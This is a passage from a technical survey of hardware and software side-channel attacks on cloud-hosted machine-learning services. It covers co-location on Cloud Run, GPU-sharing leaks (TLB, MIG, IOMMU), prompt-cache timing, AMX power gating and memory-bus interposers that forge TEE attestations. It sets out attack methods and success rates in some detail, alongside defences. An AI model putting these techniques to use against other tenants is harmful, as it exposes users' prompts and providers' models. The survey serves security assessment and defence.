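Zhao and colleagues got around this by creating repeated bursts of demand for the attacker's services, which caused Cloud Run to move some copies to additional hosts. Different services spread to different hosts. Preparing each service took at least 50 minutes. The table compares this strategy with a simple launch of 4,800 copies. The coverage columns show the average share of each victim's copies that had an attacker on the same host.

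| Data centre | Estimated hosts | Share of hosts reached by the second strategy | Coverage with a simple launch (two victims) | Coverage with bursts of demand (two victims) | Cost of bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | 474 | 59% | 0%, 0% | 97.7%, 99.7% | $24 |
| us-central1 | 1,702 | 53% | 0%, 81.0% | 61.3%, 90.0% | $23 |
| us-west1 | 199 | 82% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% | $27 |

With bursts of demand, the attacker met at least one copy of the victim's service every time. The random-placement formula would have overestimated the simple launch and underestimated the second strategy. It gives an attacker on 75 of the 474 hosts in us-east1 about an 82% chance of meeting a victim on ten of those hosts, yet the simple launch met neither victim there. With the second strategy, coverage was higher in every case than the share of hosts that the attacker occupied. The formula still shows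 how exposure grows with the number of hosts, but an assessor shouldn't use it to predict a real attack without evidence about the provider's placement rules.

The dollar figures don't include the effort of getting a suitable account. Cloud providers often limit new customers to a few copies of each service, for example ten, and raise the limit only after months of steady use. The results were somewhat weaker in Cloud Run's newer environment, which puts each container in a small virtual machine, with coverage ranging from 40.7% to 97.3%. Zhao and colleagues reported their findings to Google in August 2023, and Google classed them as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team.

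The problem also affects Microsoft's Azure Functions, a service similar to Google's, where Shao and colleagues placed programs from different accounts on the same machine. They also studied placement rules that group programs needing the same software packages, so that a machine can reuse packages it has already loaded. Under such a rule, an attacker could request the same packages as the victim to be placed on the same machine. Machine-learning services may be especially easy to target this way, because their frameworks are large and companies often disclose which ones they use. On Cloud Run, however, Zhao and colleagues found that matching the victim's processor and memory settings made no significant difference to placement.

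All this evidence comes from services in which the provider decides where to run short-lived containers, so it is less relevant to a company that rents a large virtual machine for months to serve a model. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier methods of finding neighbours among Amazon's virtual machines relied on scanning the network and stopped working once providers separated their customers' networks.

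### From a shared machine to a leaked secret

An attacker on the victim's machine still has to distinguish the victim's cache use from everyone else's. On Cloud Run, Zhao and colleagues found that other programs touched a typical cache set 11.5 times per millisecond, about 40 times as often as on a quiet laboratory machine. The best existing method for building an eviction set succeeded 98.8% of the time in the laboratory but 56.0% on Cloud Run, and attacking between 3 and 5 a.m. hardly helped.

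Preparing eviction sets for the whole cache with that method would have taken 14.6 hours, but Cloud Run ends a session after at most one hour. Zhao and colleagues reduced the time to 2.4 minutes, mainly by discarding unsuitable addresses early and testing the rest in large groups, which finishes before other customers are likely to interfere. To identify the relevant set, they looked for one whose accesses recurred at the regular rhythm of the victim's calculation.

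The complete attack targeted a program that creates digital signatures. Each signature uses a one-time secret number, and anyone who learns enough of its bits can work out the signing key. The attack recovered a median of 81% of those bits from another account's container, taking about 19 seconds on average once both programs were on the same host. The attacker had no special privileges but could send requests that made the signing program run.

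The researchers tested a signature routine with a known weakness, not a neural network, but the attack in *Cache Telepathy* might be easier to carry out in some respects because its signal changes more slowly. Its attacker checked the cache every 2,000 clock cycles, or about one microsecond on a 2 GHz processor. In the trace that Yan and colleagues published, a typical call to the copying code lasted hundreds of checks. At Cloud Run's average noise level, another program would disturb a given cache set only about once every 87 checks. Defenders should therefore not count on noise to hide a network's architecture, though a real test could reveal problems that this rough calculation ignores.

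Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, write that cloud providers remain sceptical that attackers can reach the right machine and overcome the noise. Their experiments on Cloud Run show that attackers can do both for one service and one kind of secret.

### What providers separate and what remains shared

*The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, part of a February 2024 security whitepaper (AWS, 2024), sets out AWS's policy for EC2, its service for renting virtual machines (instances). On ordinary instances, AWS reserves each processor core for one customer for as long as the instance runs, so customers don't share the small first- and second-level caches inside each core. AWS also never shares memory pages between instances. On the older A1 type, however, several instances share the second-level cache because it is also the last-level cache.

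Cheaper "burstable" instances may take turns on a core. AWS clears the core's internal state at each switch, so the next customer shouldn't find traces of the previous one. The main gap in the policy is the last-level cache, which instances of some sizes share. The table compares the policy with what Zhao and colleagues describe for Cloud Run.

| Component | Attack that needs it | Ordinary EC2 instances | Cloud Run |
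|---|---|---|---|
| Memory pages | Flush+Reload | Not shared | No deduplication between customers |
| Core and its own caches | Prime+Probe on the same core | Not shared, except A1's second-level cache | Not shared at the same time |
| Last-level cache | Prime+Probe across cores | Shared for some instance sizes | Shared |

AWS argues that most attacks on processors have relied on sharing a core and its first-level cache. This is a good reason to expect the policy to stop those attacks, but not the attack on Cloud Run, which worked from a different core through the last-level cache. Zhao and colleagues say that AWS dismisses such attacks as impractical in EC2's security documentation. They expect AWS and Azure to be vulnerable to their techniques too, but demonstrated the techniques only on Google's service.

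On its Compute Blog, AWS also describes mathematical proofs that part of Nitro, the system that runs EC2's virtual machines, keeps those machines isolated. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly. However, Prime+Probe works even on correct hardware, because it exploits the normal way a cache pushes out old data to make room for new data.

A customer can avoid sharing the last-level cache by choosing a large enough instance. AWS explains that on a typical Intel server with two processors, an instance half the largest size fills one processor and doesn't share its cache. Customers can check this because EC2 lets them see the real layout of the processor from inside the instance. They can also pay for a machine that no other customer uses. Shao and colleagues found that the cheapest dedicated machines cost $323 a month from AWS and $444 from Azure, more than ten times what the same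 work cost on the providers' on-demand services.

AWS's guarantees apply between instances, not between programs inside one. A company might rent a large instance and run its customers' code in separate containers, alongside the model that serves those customers. The containers run under one operating system, can share library pages and may take turns on the same cores. Even Flush+Reload could become possible again, and the company would have to prevent it, because AWS treats the whole instance as belonging to one customer.

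## Shared clouds: GPUs, host memory and prompt caches

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are so expensive that owners often divide one among several users. What an attacker can observe depends on how the owner divides the GPU. The table lists five arrangements, from most to least sharing.

| Arrangement | What each customer has alone | What customers still share | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
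| Time-slicing | The computing units, during their turn | The GPU's caches, memory hardware and scheduler | Containers on Amazon EKS; NVIDIA Run:ai |
| Virtual GPU (vGPU) | A virtual machine, a portion of GPU memory, and the computing units during their turn | Caches, address-translation buffers and scheduler | Azure NVadsA10 v5; some Alibaba, Tencent and Vultr machines |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Computing units, a section of the L2 cache and a section of GPU memory | The link to the CPU and, between containers, the driver | Containers on data-centre GPUs |
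| Separate GPUs in one server | A whole GPU | Main memory and sometimes the links between GPUs | Clouds that rent out single GPUs |
| Service only | An account | The model server and sometimes its prompt cache | Language-model APIs |

Attacks on the first four arrangements generally take co-location for granted, so the difficulty of reaching the victim's machine applies to them as well.

### Time-slicing

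Kubernetes, which distributes containers across machines, lets an administrator use time-slicing to present one GPU as several replicas and give each to a different workload. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that replicas, unlike MIG instances, have no memory or fault isolation from one another. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning for EKS, its Kubernetes service, and recommends time-slicing for programs that leave the GPU idle much of the time. Run:ai, NVIDIA's product for scheduling GPU work, adds a quota. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Time-Slicing*, each workload gets exactly the share of memory it requested and an even share of running time. The quota does not limit what information a workload can obtain about others on the same GPU.

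On EKS, the AWS customer decides which containers run on a GPU, so containers that share one usually belong to the same company. Time-slicing becomes a security problem when that company runs code written by its own customers, or when an attacker has taken over one of the containers.

Some early attacks on shared GPUs read performance counters, which record events such as memory accesses to help programmers speed up their code. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari and colleagues used the counters to infer a victim's keystrokes, the websites they visited and the number of neurons in a small neural network. NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to privileged users. In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei and colleagues got around the restriction by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine, then inferred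 the hyperparameters of networks that another virtual machine was training on the same GPU. An assessor should therefore check whether tenants can choose their own driver, not just whether the current one restricts the counters.

Kim and colleagues' own attack needs no counters, only a timer that any program can use. It exploits the limit of about 2 milliseconds on each program's turn. The attacker runs an empty loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds. The loop can't finish in one turn, so the GPU interrupts it, runs the victim's program and then returns to the loop. The attacker measures

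elapsed time ≈ 2.5 ms + length of the victim's turn + 0.2 ms of overhead

A reading of 3.2 milliseconds means the victim's turn lasted 0.5 milliseconds. By running the loop repeatedly, the attacker records how long the victim used the GPU each time. The loop does no memory operations, so partitioning the cache wouldn't stop the attack.

The researchers tested this on three desktop graphics cards while the victim trained one of 20 well-known image-recognition networks. A classifier identified the network with an average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, of 94.4%. The score hardly changed when the victim used training images that the attacker had not profiled. Other programs running on the GPU lowered it much more. The score was 85.9% when the number of background programs was the same during profiling and attack. When the numbers differed, it fell to 67.7% on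 average and 50.2% in the worst case.

Kim and colleagues call this "model recovery", but the classifier can only choose among the 20 designs it has already seen. It would help an attacker who wants to know which public model a company has adopted, but not one who wants to copy a new architecture or any weights. The attacker also sees the same pattern many times during training, but not during a single inference. Kim and colleagues suggest defending against the attack by giving every program turns of equal length, whether or not it needs all the time, but they did not test this.

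Tenants who share a GPU's memory may also face active attacks such as GPUHammer, which uses Rowhammer to flip bits in that memory and can make a neural network less accurate.

### Virtual GPUs

NVIDIA's vGPU technology lets the software that runs a server's virtual machines give each one a portion of GPU memory and turns on the computing units. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) lists Azure's NVadsA10 v5 series, Alibaba's sgn and vgn families, Tencent's GNV4v instances and Vultr's shared GPUs as cloud products that use it. The virtual machines sharing a GPU can belong to unrelated customers, unlike the containers in a company's own cluster.

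Programs from different virtual machines take turns on the GPU and never run at the same moment. This rules out attacks that depend on two programs competing for a component, so the attacker needs a component that still holds traces of the victim's turn when the attacker's turn begins. Jin and colleagues used the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent translations from a program's addresses to physical memory addresses. They applied Prime+Probe to it, checking which of the attacker's translations had disappeared after the victim's turn. A data cache would be less useful because a program can overwrite most of it in a turn lasting milliseconds. The TLB covers much more memory, so it preserves a clearer pattern.

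The attacker's small share of memory initially made the TLB hard to fill. On the NVIDIA A10, the GPU that most of these products use, the last-level TLB has 256 sets of eight entries. Under vGPU, programs written with CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, get memory in 2-megabyte pages, so each TLB entry covers 32 megabytes. Filling the whole TLB would take 256 × 8 × 32 megabytes, or 64 gigabytes, but a virtual A10 commonly has between 4 and 12 gigabytes. Jin and colleagues found that memory requested through a graphics interface comes in 64-kilobyte pages instead. Each entry then covers 1 megabyte, so 2 gigabytes are enough to fill the TLB. Cloud providers therefore can't rely on small memory allocations to prevent the attack.

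They targeted virtual desktops and a video game. After training a classifier on traces from one virtual machine, they identified with 91% accuracy which of 100 websites a user was visiting in another. They also detected hidden opponents in Counter-Strike 2. Neither target was a neural network. The same signal might distinguish models that use memory differently, but like other address-based signals it would not reveal the values of the weights.

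Jin and colleagues expect less interference from other customers on GPUs than researchers have found on CPUs, because fewer customers share each GPU and they tend to release it as soon as they finish. The team reported the attack to NVIDIA, which decided it was not a bug but said newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better.

### Multi-Instance GPU

Because MIG divides the L2 cache between instances, an attacker in one instance cannot push out the cached data of a victim in another. Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed this in *Behind Bars* (2026), but found that the victim's activity still affects the attacker's timing.

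The leak comes from the way the CPU sends work to the GPU, as a series of small programs called kernels. Each kernel does one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launches about 19,000 kernels. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs, each launch triggers a memory barrier, an operation that makes earlier memory accesses finish before later ones begin. The barrier affects the L2 cache of every instance, not just the victim's, and slows one kind of read. An attacker who repeatedly times that read can see when the victim launches kernels.

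Different language models launch kernels in different patterns. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 20 models from these patterns, with an F1 score of 94.3%. They could also see when a model finished processing the prompt and began to write, because it then launched kernels more often. A model writes one token at a time, so the length of this second stage gives the length of the reply. For GPT-Neo replies of 30 to 100 tokens, the attack found the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time.

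This precision depends on the victim processing one request at a time. With several at once, the attacker can see the lengths of the replies but can't match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that people are more likely to use MIG for light workloads, where single requests are common. Their accuracy figures also come from a GPU with no other tenants. They measured the effect of other tenants only on a covert channel, in which a program in one instance deliberately sends data to a program in another. Two other busy tenants reduced the channel's capacity from 1.57 to 0.77 kilobits per second.

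The attack worked on the H100 and H200 but not on the older A100 and A30, where launching a kernel doesn't trigger a barrier. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on the older generation that identified image-recognition networks across MIG instances through a shared TLB, though only while the victim was loading the model. NVIDIA says it has fixed this on Hopper. A threat model that relies on MIG should therefore specify the GPU, because the known leaks differ between generations.

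*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a further leak in NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module and lets the GPU use the CPU's memory directly. Hardware counters record how often the GPU reads each region of that memory. After 256 reads, the driver moves the page being read into the GPU's own memory. Even under MIG, tenants share the counters and the driver. An attacker can keep reading a page of their own and time how long the driver takes to move it. A delay suggests that the driver is busy with another tenant.

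Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to identify language models with roughly 90% accuracy or better. When they trained the classifier on a GH200 at one provider and tested it on a GH200 at another, accuracy on 20 models fell to 72%. This is still far above the 5% expected from guessing, and it is the better estimate for an attacker who has to train the classifier on a different machine. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, they also estimated the combined length of prompt and reply to within 4.6 tokens on average. That experiment used only 20 prompts and assumed the attacker had already identified the model.

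Tenants share the driver because they receive their MIG instances in containers. NVIDIA's vGPU software, which would give each tenant a separate virtual machine and driver, doesn't support the GH200's type of CPU. Even where vGPU is available, it may not fully isolate tenants. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another attack, MIGraine, that crosses MIG instances even when each one belongs to a separate vGPU.

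NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue, because the information is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its high-speed connection. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the information is coarse, since neither MIG attack recovered weights or text. The leak may not matter for a chatbot whose provider advertises the model it uses, but it could matter for a medical service that gives a short reply to healthy patients and a long one to the rest. Given NVIDIA's position, an operator of such a service should not wait for a patch.

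### Separate GPUs in one server

A customer who rents a whole GPU shares none of its caches or computing units, but data still travels between that GPU and the rest of the server. Some servers link their GPUs through NVLink. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrates leakage through this link, partly by reading NVLink performance counters that NVIDIA leaves open to ordinary users. The restrictions that followed *Rendered Insecure* therefore don't cover every counter.

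In the attack by Song and colleagues, which needs neither NVLink nor counters, a tenant on one GPU times reads from main memory while the victim uses another. The victim slows these reads through a chain of events:

1. The victim's GPU writes data to main memory.
2. A component called the IOMMU translates each address that the GPU uses into a physical address. It keeps recent translations in a small buffer.
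3. If the GPU writes to many different pages, the buffer runs out of space, and the IOMMU has to look up translations in tables stored in main memory.
4. These lookups compete with the attacker's reads at the memory controller.

The number of pages therefore matters as well as the amount of data. When a test program wrote 4 gigabytes per second across a large region, the attacker's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer. When it wrote at the same speed to a small region, the strong signal disappeared. Song and colleagues summarise this as

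signal ≈ k × bandwidth × f(footprint)

where the footprint is the amount of memory the victim writes to, k is a constant, and f rises from nearly zero before levelling off at around 24 mebibytes (MiB). They did not observe the lookups directly. To check the explanation, they switched off address translation, and the signal vanished. It returned when they switched translation back on.

Only writes from the GPU to main memory produce the strong signal, and a model that fits entirely in GPU memory makes few of them. The exposed models are those too large for their GPU, which move some of their data between GPU memory and main memory as they run.

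To estimate the length of a reply, the attacker measures how long the reads stay slow. The headline result is a rank correlation of 0.99 between estimated and true lengths. A rank correlation of 1 means that the attacker can sort the replies perfectly from shortest to longest, but doesn't mean that the token counts are exact. Results varied with the conditions:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Researchers set the reply lengths, and the attacker separates the replies correctly | Rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.998 across five models |
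| The model decides when to stop, up to 256 tokens | Rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Fresh runs of the three larger models, including failures | Attack completed on 6 of 9 |
| Requests one second apart or less | Replies merge, and the attack fails |
| Production server with bursts of writes | No better than guessing |

The attack failed on a third of fresh runs because the attacker could not tell where each reply began and ended. The normal read time can drift by 250 to 400 nanoseconds in a minute, which is more than the signal, so the attacker may join several replies or split one. Even when the attacker separated the replies correctly, the attack usually sorted them into short, medium and long no more accurately than a simple measure of how busy the victim was. The attack also requires the memory to be under load already, or the attacker to create that load.

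The same measurement can sometimes reveal that a model has refused a request, since a refusal is often shorter than an answer. For the smallest model, the attack distinguished refusals from answers with a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. For a 14-billion-parameter version, it reached 65% and 82% on two runs and failed on a third. It did not work on Mistral-7B, which answered nearly all the forbidden questions at full length.

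Two cooperating programs can also use the channel to pass data between GPUs, but at only 20 bits per second, so a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds. The attacker must already have a program running on the victim's side, and the channel only sends out data which that program has already obtained.

### Why the production server did not leak

Song and colleagues also tested vLLM, widely used software for serving language models, with an add-on called LMCache that moves stored results to main memory. They tried four workloads, including one with 48 simultaneous requests, and the attacker never did better than guessing. Writes peaked at 8.5 gigabytes per second but came in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with long gaps between them. In a separate test with artificial traffic, a continuous stream was much easier to detect than bursts with the same peak rate.

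The researchers found no detectable signal below an average of about 2 gigabytes per second, but an operator should not treat this as a safe limit. It comes from a single experiment on one rented server, and on their own workstation the researchers detected a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing less than 1 gigabyte per second. The production server and the most exposed model also ran on different machines, so the bursts may not be the only reason for the difference.

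### Two defences for shared host memory

The more direct defence is to place customers who distrust each other on different memory controllers, because the delay almost disappears when they don't share one. In a test on a rented server, the attacker's results with separate controllers were close to chance. This defence gives the provider less flexibility, since a server with two controllers could hold only two such customers, however many GPUs it had. The provider decides which GPUs to assign, so a customer usually can't arrange this alone.

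A victim can also pad its memory use by writing to extra memory, so that every task appears to use the same amount. Song and colleagues call this footprint flattening, and tested it against an attacker who retrained while the defence was running. Without padding, the attacker distinguished a small footprint from a large one with 96% balanced accuracy. Padding to 64 MiB reduced this to 70%, and padding to 256 MiB to 47%, about chance.

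This test measured only whether the attacker could tell two footprints apart. It did not cover estimating a reply's length, which depends on when the writing starts and stops, so the extra writes would presumably have to continue between replies to hide the length. Song and colleagues have not measured how much the padding would slow a real service. Disabling performance counters, a common recommendation for shared GPUs, would have no effect, because the attacker uses only a timer.

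### Attackers who share only a service

An API customer runs no code on the provider's machines but can time the replies. If a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, many services reuse the results stored in the key-value cache, so the reply starts sooner. When customers share the cache, a fast start can reveal that another customer has recently sent the same opening words.

An attacker can use a shared prompt cache to guess another customer's prompt one piece at a time. Suppose the attacker knows how a form letter begins and wants the next five tokens, with 100 plausible candidates for each. Guessing all five together could take 100⁵, or 10 billion, attempts. If the attacker can use the cache to check each token separately, 500 are enough. PromptPeek, an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reconstructs prompts this way. Each guess also enters the cache,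 so the attacker can't simply repeat it to average out noise.

Some serving software reuses results only in complete blocks, for example of 16 tokens, so an attacker must guess a whole block correctly before seeing any difference. This makes free text much harder to recover, but it does little to protect a form in which only the name of a disease varies.

Commercial services have had this weakness too. In a 2025 audit of language-model APIs, Stanford researchers found timing evidence that several providers, including OpenAI, shared cached prompts among all their customers. Some providers changed this after the researchers contacted them. Newer forms of caching may bring the problem back. Song and colleagues describe SpliceLeak, a 2026 attack on systems that add retrieved documents to a prompt and can reuse cached results from the middle of the text as well as the beginning.

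Separate caches for each customer stop one customer from testing guesses about another's prompts, but the service then has to process common text again for each customer. Selective sharing is a compromise in which customers share only the cached text that contains nothing private. If every request starts with the same 2,000 tokens of public instructions and adds 100 private ones, sharing the instructions covers 95% of the input. Private text is hard to identify, because a template may look harmless until someone fills in a patient's name. Sharing only text that the provider wrote is therefore safer than trying to detect sensitive words.

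Prompt-cache timing is a software side channel rather than a microarchitectural one, although it resembles an attack on a CPU cache. The serving software creates the prompt cache and controls who can reuse each entry. Response times differ because the software skips computation when it reuses an entry, which would happen on any processor. Changing the software can therefore remove the leak, while giving the model server its own GPU would not help.

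Someone who can see a user's network traffic, such as an internet provider or a person on the same Wi-Fi network, can try to infer what a chat is about without having an account with the service. Chat services usually send a reply a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the approximate size of each packet or the time between packets. Whisper Leak, which Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, trains a classifier on these sizes and timings to recognise whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. The pattern comes from how the service divides and sends its replies, so this is not a physical or microarchitectural side channel either.

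Packet sizes and timing can also reveal the length of a reply, which Song and colleagues and Gu and colleagues inferred from shared hardware. A provider that moves a customer to a private server to hide reply lengths should therefore also disguise the traffic, for example by adding random padding or sending several tokens together. Padding uses more bandwidth, and grouping tokens makes the reply appear less smoothly. The hardware attacks remain relevant when the attacker cannot see the victim's network traffic, as is likely for a stranger renting a neighboring GPU.

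## Data centres where physical leakage still matters

Physical leakage still matters in a data centre when software inside the machine can observe power, or when the attacker has access to the room. Threat models for clouds tend to leave it out on the assumption that measuring it requires physical access, which attackers don't have.

### Energy meters that software can read

In *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025) sort power attacks by how the attacker gets the measurements. Attaching a probe requires physical access to the machine, but an attacker without that access can read a software interface or work remotely from something that changes with power, such as response time.

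Intel processors have a built-in energy meter called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which operating systems use to manage power. The PLATYPUS attack (2020) used this meter in place of an oscilloscope. The meter updates only about once a millisecond, and a 3 GHz processor completes three million clock cycles in that time. A reading can't isolate a single multiplication, so the attacker makes the processor repeat the same operation many times until a small difference appears in the total. The researchers did not attack a neural network, but they recovered cryptographic keys this way, some of them from SGX enclaves, areas of memory that Intel's hardware protects even from the operating system.

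When PLATYPUS appeared, any program on a typical Linux machine could read the processor's power meter. Linux developers and Intel then restricted the meter to administrators, and *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack as no longer available to ordinary users. A co-tenant on an up-to-date cloud server shouldn't be able to read the meter unless the provider has exposed it by mistake. The restriction doesn't stop the operator, who administers the host.

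### Power limits that change the clock speed

Hertzbleed (2022) exploits differences in power consumption by sending requests and timing the replies, so the attacker needs no power meter. A processor that reaches its power limit lowers its clock speed, and how soon it does so depends partly on the data it is processing. The data can therefore affect how long a reply takes.

Programmers often protect cryptographic code by making it take the same number of clock cycles whatever the secret. This doesn't stop Hertzbleed, because the cycles themselves get longer. A task of three billion cycles takes 1.000 seconds at 3.00 GHz and 1.010 seconds at 2.97 GHz. Dense neural-network layers also take nearly the same number of cycles whatever their weights, so Hertzbleed could in principle reveal something about those weights.

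In practice the channel is very slow. The original attack recovered a cryptographic key, and Dizani and colleagues put its maximum rate at 10.5 bits an hour. At that rate, leaking a million 8-bit weights would take 87 years. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues tried Hertzbleed over a busy production network and could not recover any bits reliably (*GATEBLEED*, 2025). Intel and AMD chose not to patch their processors and instead advised developers of cryptographic software to change their code. The channel is therefore still open on many cloud processors, but it poses little threat to a model's weights.

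### Timing a processor's matrix unit

Recent Intel Xeon server processors include a matrix multiplier called AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions) to run neural networks without a GPU. To save power, the processor switches the unit off in stages when it is idle. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that one multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if a program has just used the unit, and up to 20,000 if the unit has been idle long enough to power down fully. The delay is about 10 microseconds, roughly a hundred times the difference between reading from a cache and reading from memory.

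GATEBLEED uses this delay to find out whether the victim has just used the unit. The attacker's program runs on the same core and times a multiplication of its own. A fast result means the victim's program has kept the unit powered up. The weights don't affect this timing, but in some models the amount of work varies from input to input, and that variation can be sensitive. An early-exit model, for example, stops partway through its layers once its confidence in an answer is high enough. Membership inference relies on such confidence, so an early exit is evidence that the input was in the training data.

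| What the attacker inferred | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether an image-recognition network exited early | 99.7% accuracy |
| Whether a sentence was in the training data of an early-exit language model | 81% accuracy |
| Which of two sub-networks ("experts") processed an input, when their depths differed by at least eight layers | 100% accuracy |
| The same, when they differed by three layers | 69% accuracy |
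| The same, when they differed by two layers | 46% accuracy, no better than guessing |

The results for experts may not apply to many real models, because Kalyanapu and colleagues gave their two experts different depths. Mixtral, the open language model on which they based the experiment, has experts that are all the same size. The image-recognition result is better evidence of a power channel, because the short and long routes through that network took about the same total time, so an attacker could not have told them apart by timing the whole calculation.

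They also describe remote attackers who time a model's replies without running any code on the server. In one test, reply times differed by about 500,000 cycles depending on whether the input was in the training data. At least part of that gap is probably unrelated to power, since a model that stops after 12 of its 24 layers skips half the computation.

Whether GATEBLEED works on a given cloud depends on who can use the same core. AWS's policy of not sharing cores on ordinary instances should stop the local attack between customers, but not between programs inside one instance. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 the server maker Lenovo released a firmware update that removes the longest delays. For other servers, the assessor would have to ask the manufacturer whether a similar update exists. Models that run entirely on GPUs don't use AMX.

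THOR, from the same research group, shows that AMX can also leak whether a weight is zero. The unit works faster when the numbers it multiplies include zeros. A program of 1,000 multiplications averaged 54,005 cycles with no zeros and 38,747 with all zeros. The attacker runs an ordinary program on any core of the victim's server and sends inputs with randomly placed zeros to the model. For each input, the attacker also sends the opposite pattern, with zeros and non-zeros swapped, and notes which of the two takes longer. If a position is usually non-zero in the slower pattern, the corresponding weight is probably non-zero.

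Dizani and colleagues took 50 minutes to correctly identify which of 64 weights were zero. Rakin proposes using this kind of coarse information to help train a copy. However, the victim was a single-layer network whose inputs the attacker controlled directly. At the same rate, finding the zeros among a million weights would take about a year and a half. The attack still worked after Lenovo's update.

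### Sensors that a co-tenant builds

FPGAs give a co-tenant a more direct view of power, because customers design their own circuits, which can include a voltage sensor. All the circuits on one FPGA share a power supply. When one draws more power, the voltage dips slightly and signals across the chip slow down. The sensor sends a pulse along a chain of logic elements and counts how many it passes in one clock cycle. If the pulse usually passes 100 elements and now passes 97, the voltage has fallen.

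In *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2021), Moini, Tian and colleagues used such a sensor to recover images of handwritten digits from a circuit that was recognising them using a neural network with one-bit weights. The best recovered image had a correlation with the original of 79% on the researchers' own boards and 72% on FPGAs rented from AWS. The attack revealed the network's inputs but not its weights. Digits are also easier to recover than most pictures because they have large blank areas and simple strokes.

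AWS rents each FPGA to one customer at a time, so the researchers themselves placed both circuits on the AWS chips. The experiment shows that the sensor works on cloud hardware, not that one AWS customer can spy on another. An attack would become possible if a provider divided an FPGA between customers, or if a company combined its own design with an untrusted supplier's circuit on one chip.

### What confidential computing covers

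The operator of an ordinary cloud server doesn't need a side channel, because it controls the software beneath every virtual machine and can read a model's weights or a user's prompts from memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this with hardware-enforced encryption and isolation. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a survey of over 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organisations already used it in production and 57% said they were testing it.

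The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Before sending it anything secret, the customer asks for an attestation, a signed statement of what code is running and on what kind of chip. The customer can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer, and so trusts Intel or AMD to vouch for a machine that somebody else runs.

| Technology | What it protects | Whom it is meant to keep out | What it leaves out |
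|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | The operating system and all other software on the machine | Physical attacks on the memory bus |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The operator's software, including the hypervisor that runs the virtual machines | Physical attacks on the memory bus |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The operator's software, including the hypervisor | Physical attacks |
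| NVIDIA H100 confidential mode | A model and its data on the GPU | The operator's software, and anyone reading the connection between CPU and GPU | Sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU |

NVIDIA encrypts data on its way to the H100 but not in the GPU's memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and is hard to probe. The GPU also depends on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, so a weakness in Intel's or AMD's technology can affect it.

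This encryption does not hide power draw, because a processor has to decrypt numbers before it can multiply them. PLATYPUS recovered keys from SGX enclaves, and Kalyanapu and colleagues measured the AMX delays from inside an SGX enclave. In principle, the encryption does not hide electromagnetic emission either, and a graphics card's emission can leak detectable information about model weights from a metre away.

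### The 2025 attacks on the memory bus

A much cheaper physical attack targets the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded which memory addresses an enclave used, with equipment usually said to cost about $170,000. Three research projects in 2025 went further for far less money. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

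| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, used in newer servers |
| What the interposer does | Redirects the processor to the wrong memory location | Records encrypted traffic | Records encrypted traffic |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Technologies affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
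| Main consequence | The attacker can read and, on SGX, change protected memory | The attacker obtains a key for signing attestations | The attacker can forge attestations for Intel machines and extract secrets from AMD ones |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an attacker who learns which encrypted value stands for "yes" can recognise it every time, even though they can't decrypt it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel adopted this design to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

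The attacker in TEE.fail needs control of the operating system as well as access to the motherboard, because the researchers could record only one memory channel and had to steer the secret data onto it. An outside burglar would have difficulty getting both, but a server's operator has them by default.

A forged attestation could expose a whole neural network, although none of the three projects set out to steal a model's weights. An attacker who has one can run a customer's workload on an unprotected machine and read everything, while the customer's checks still pass. Chuang and colleagues did this with the software behind a language-model service. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check for confidential computing without any protection in place.

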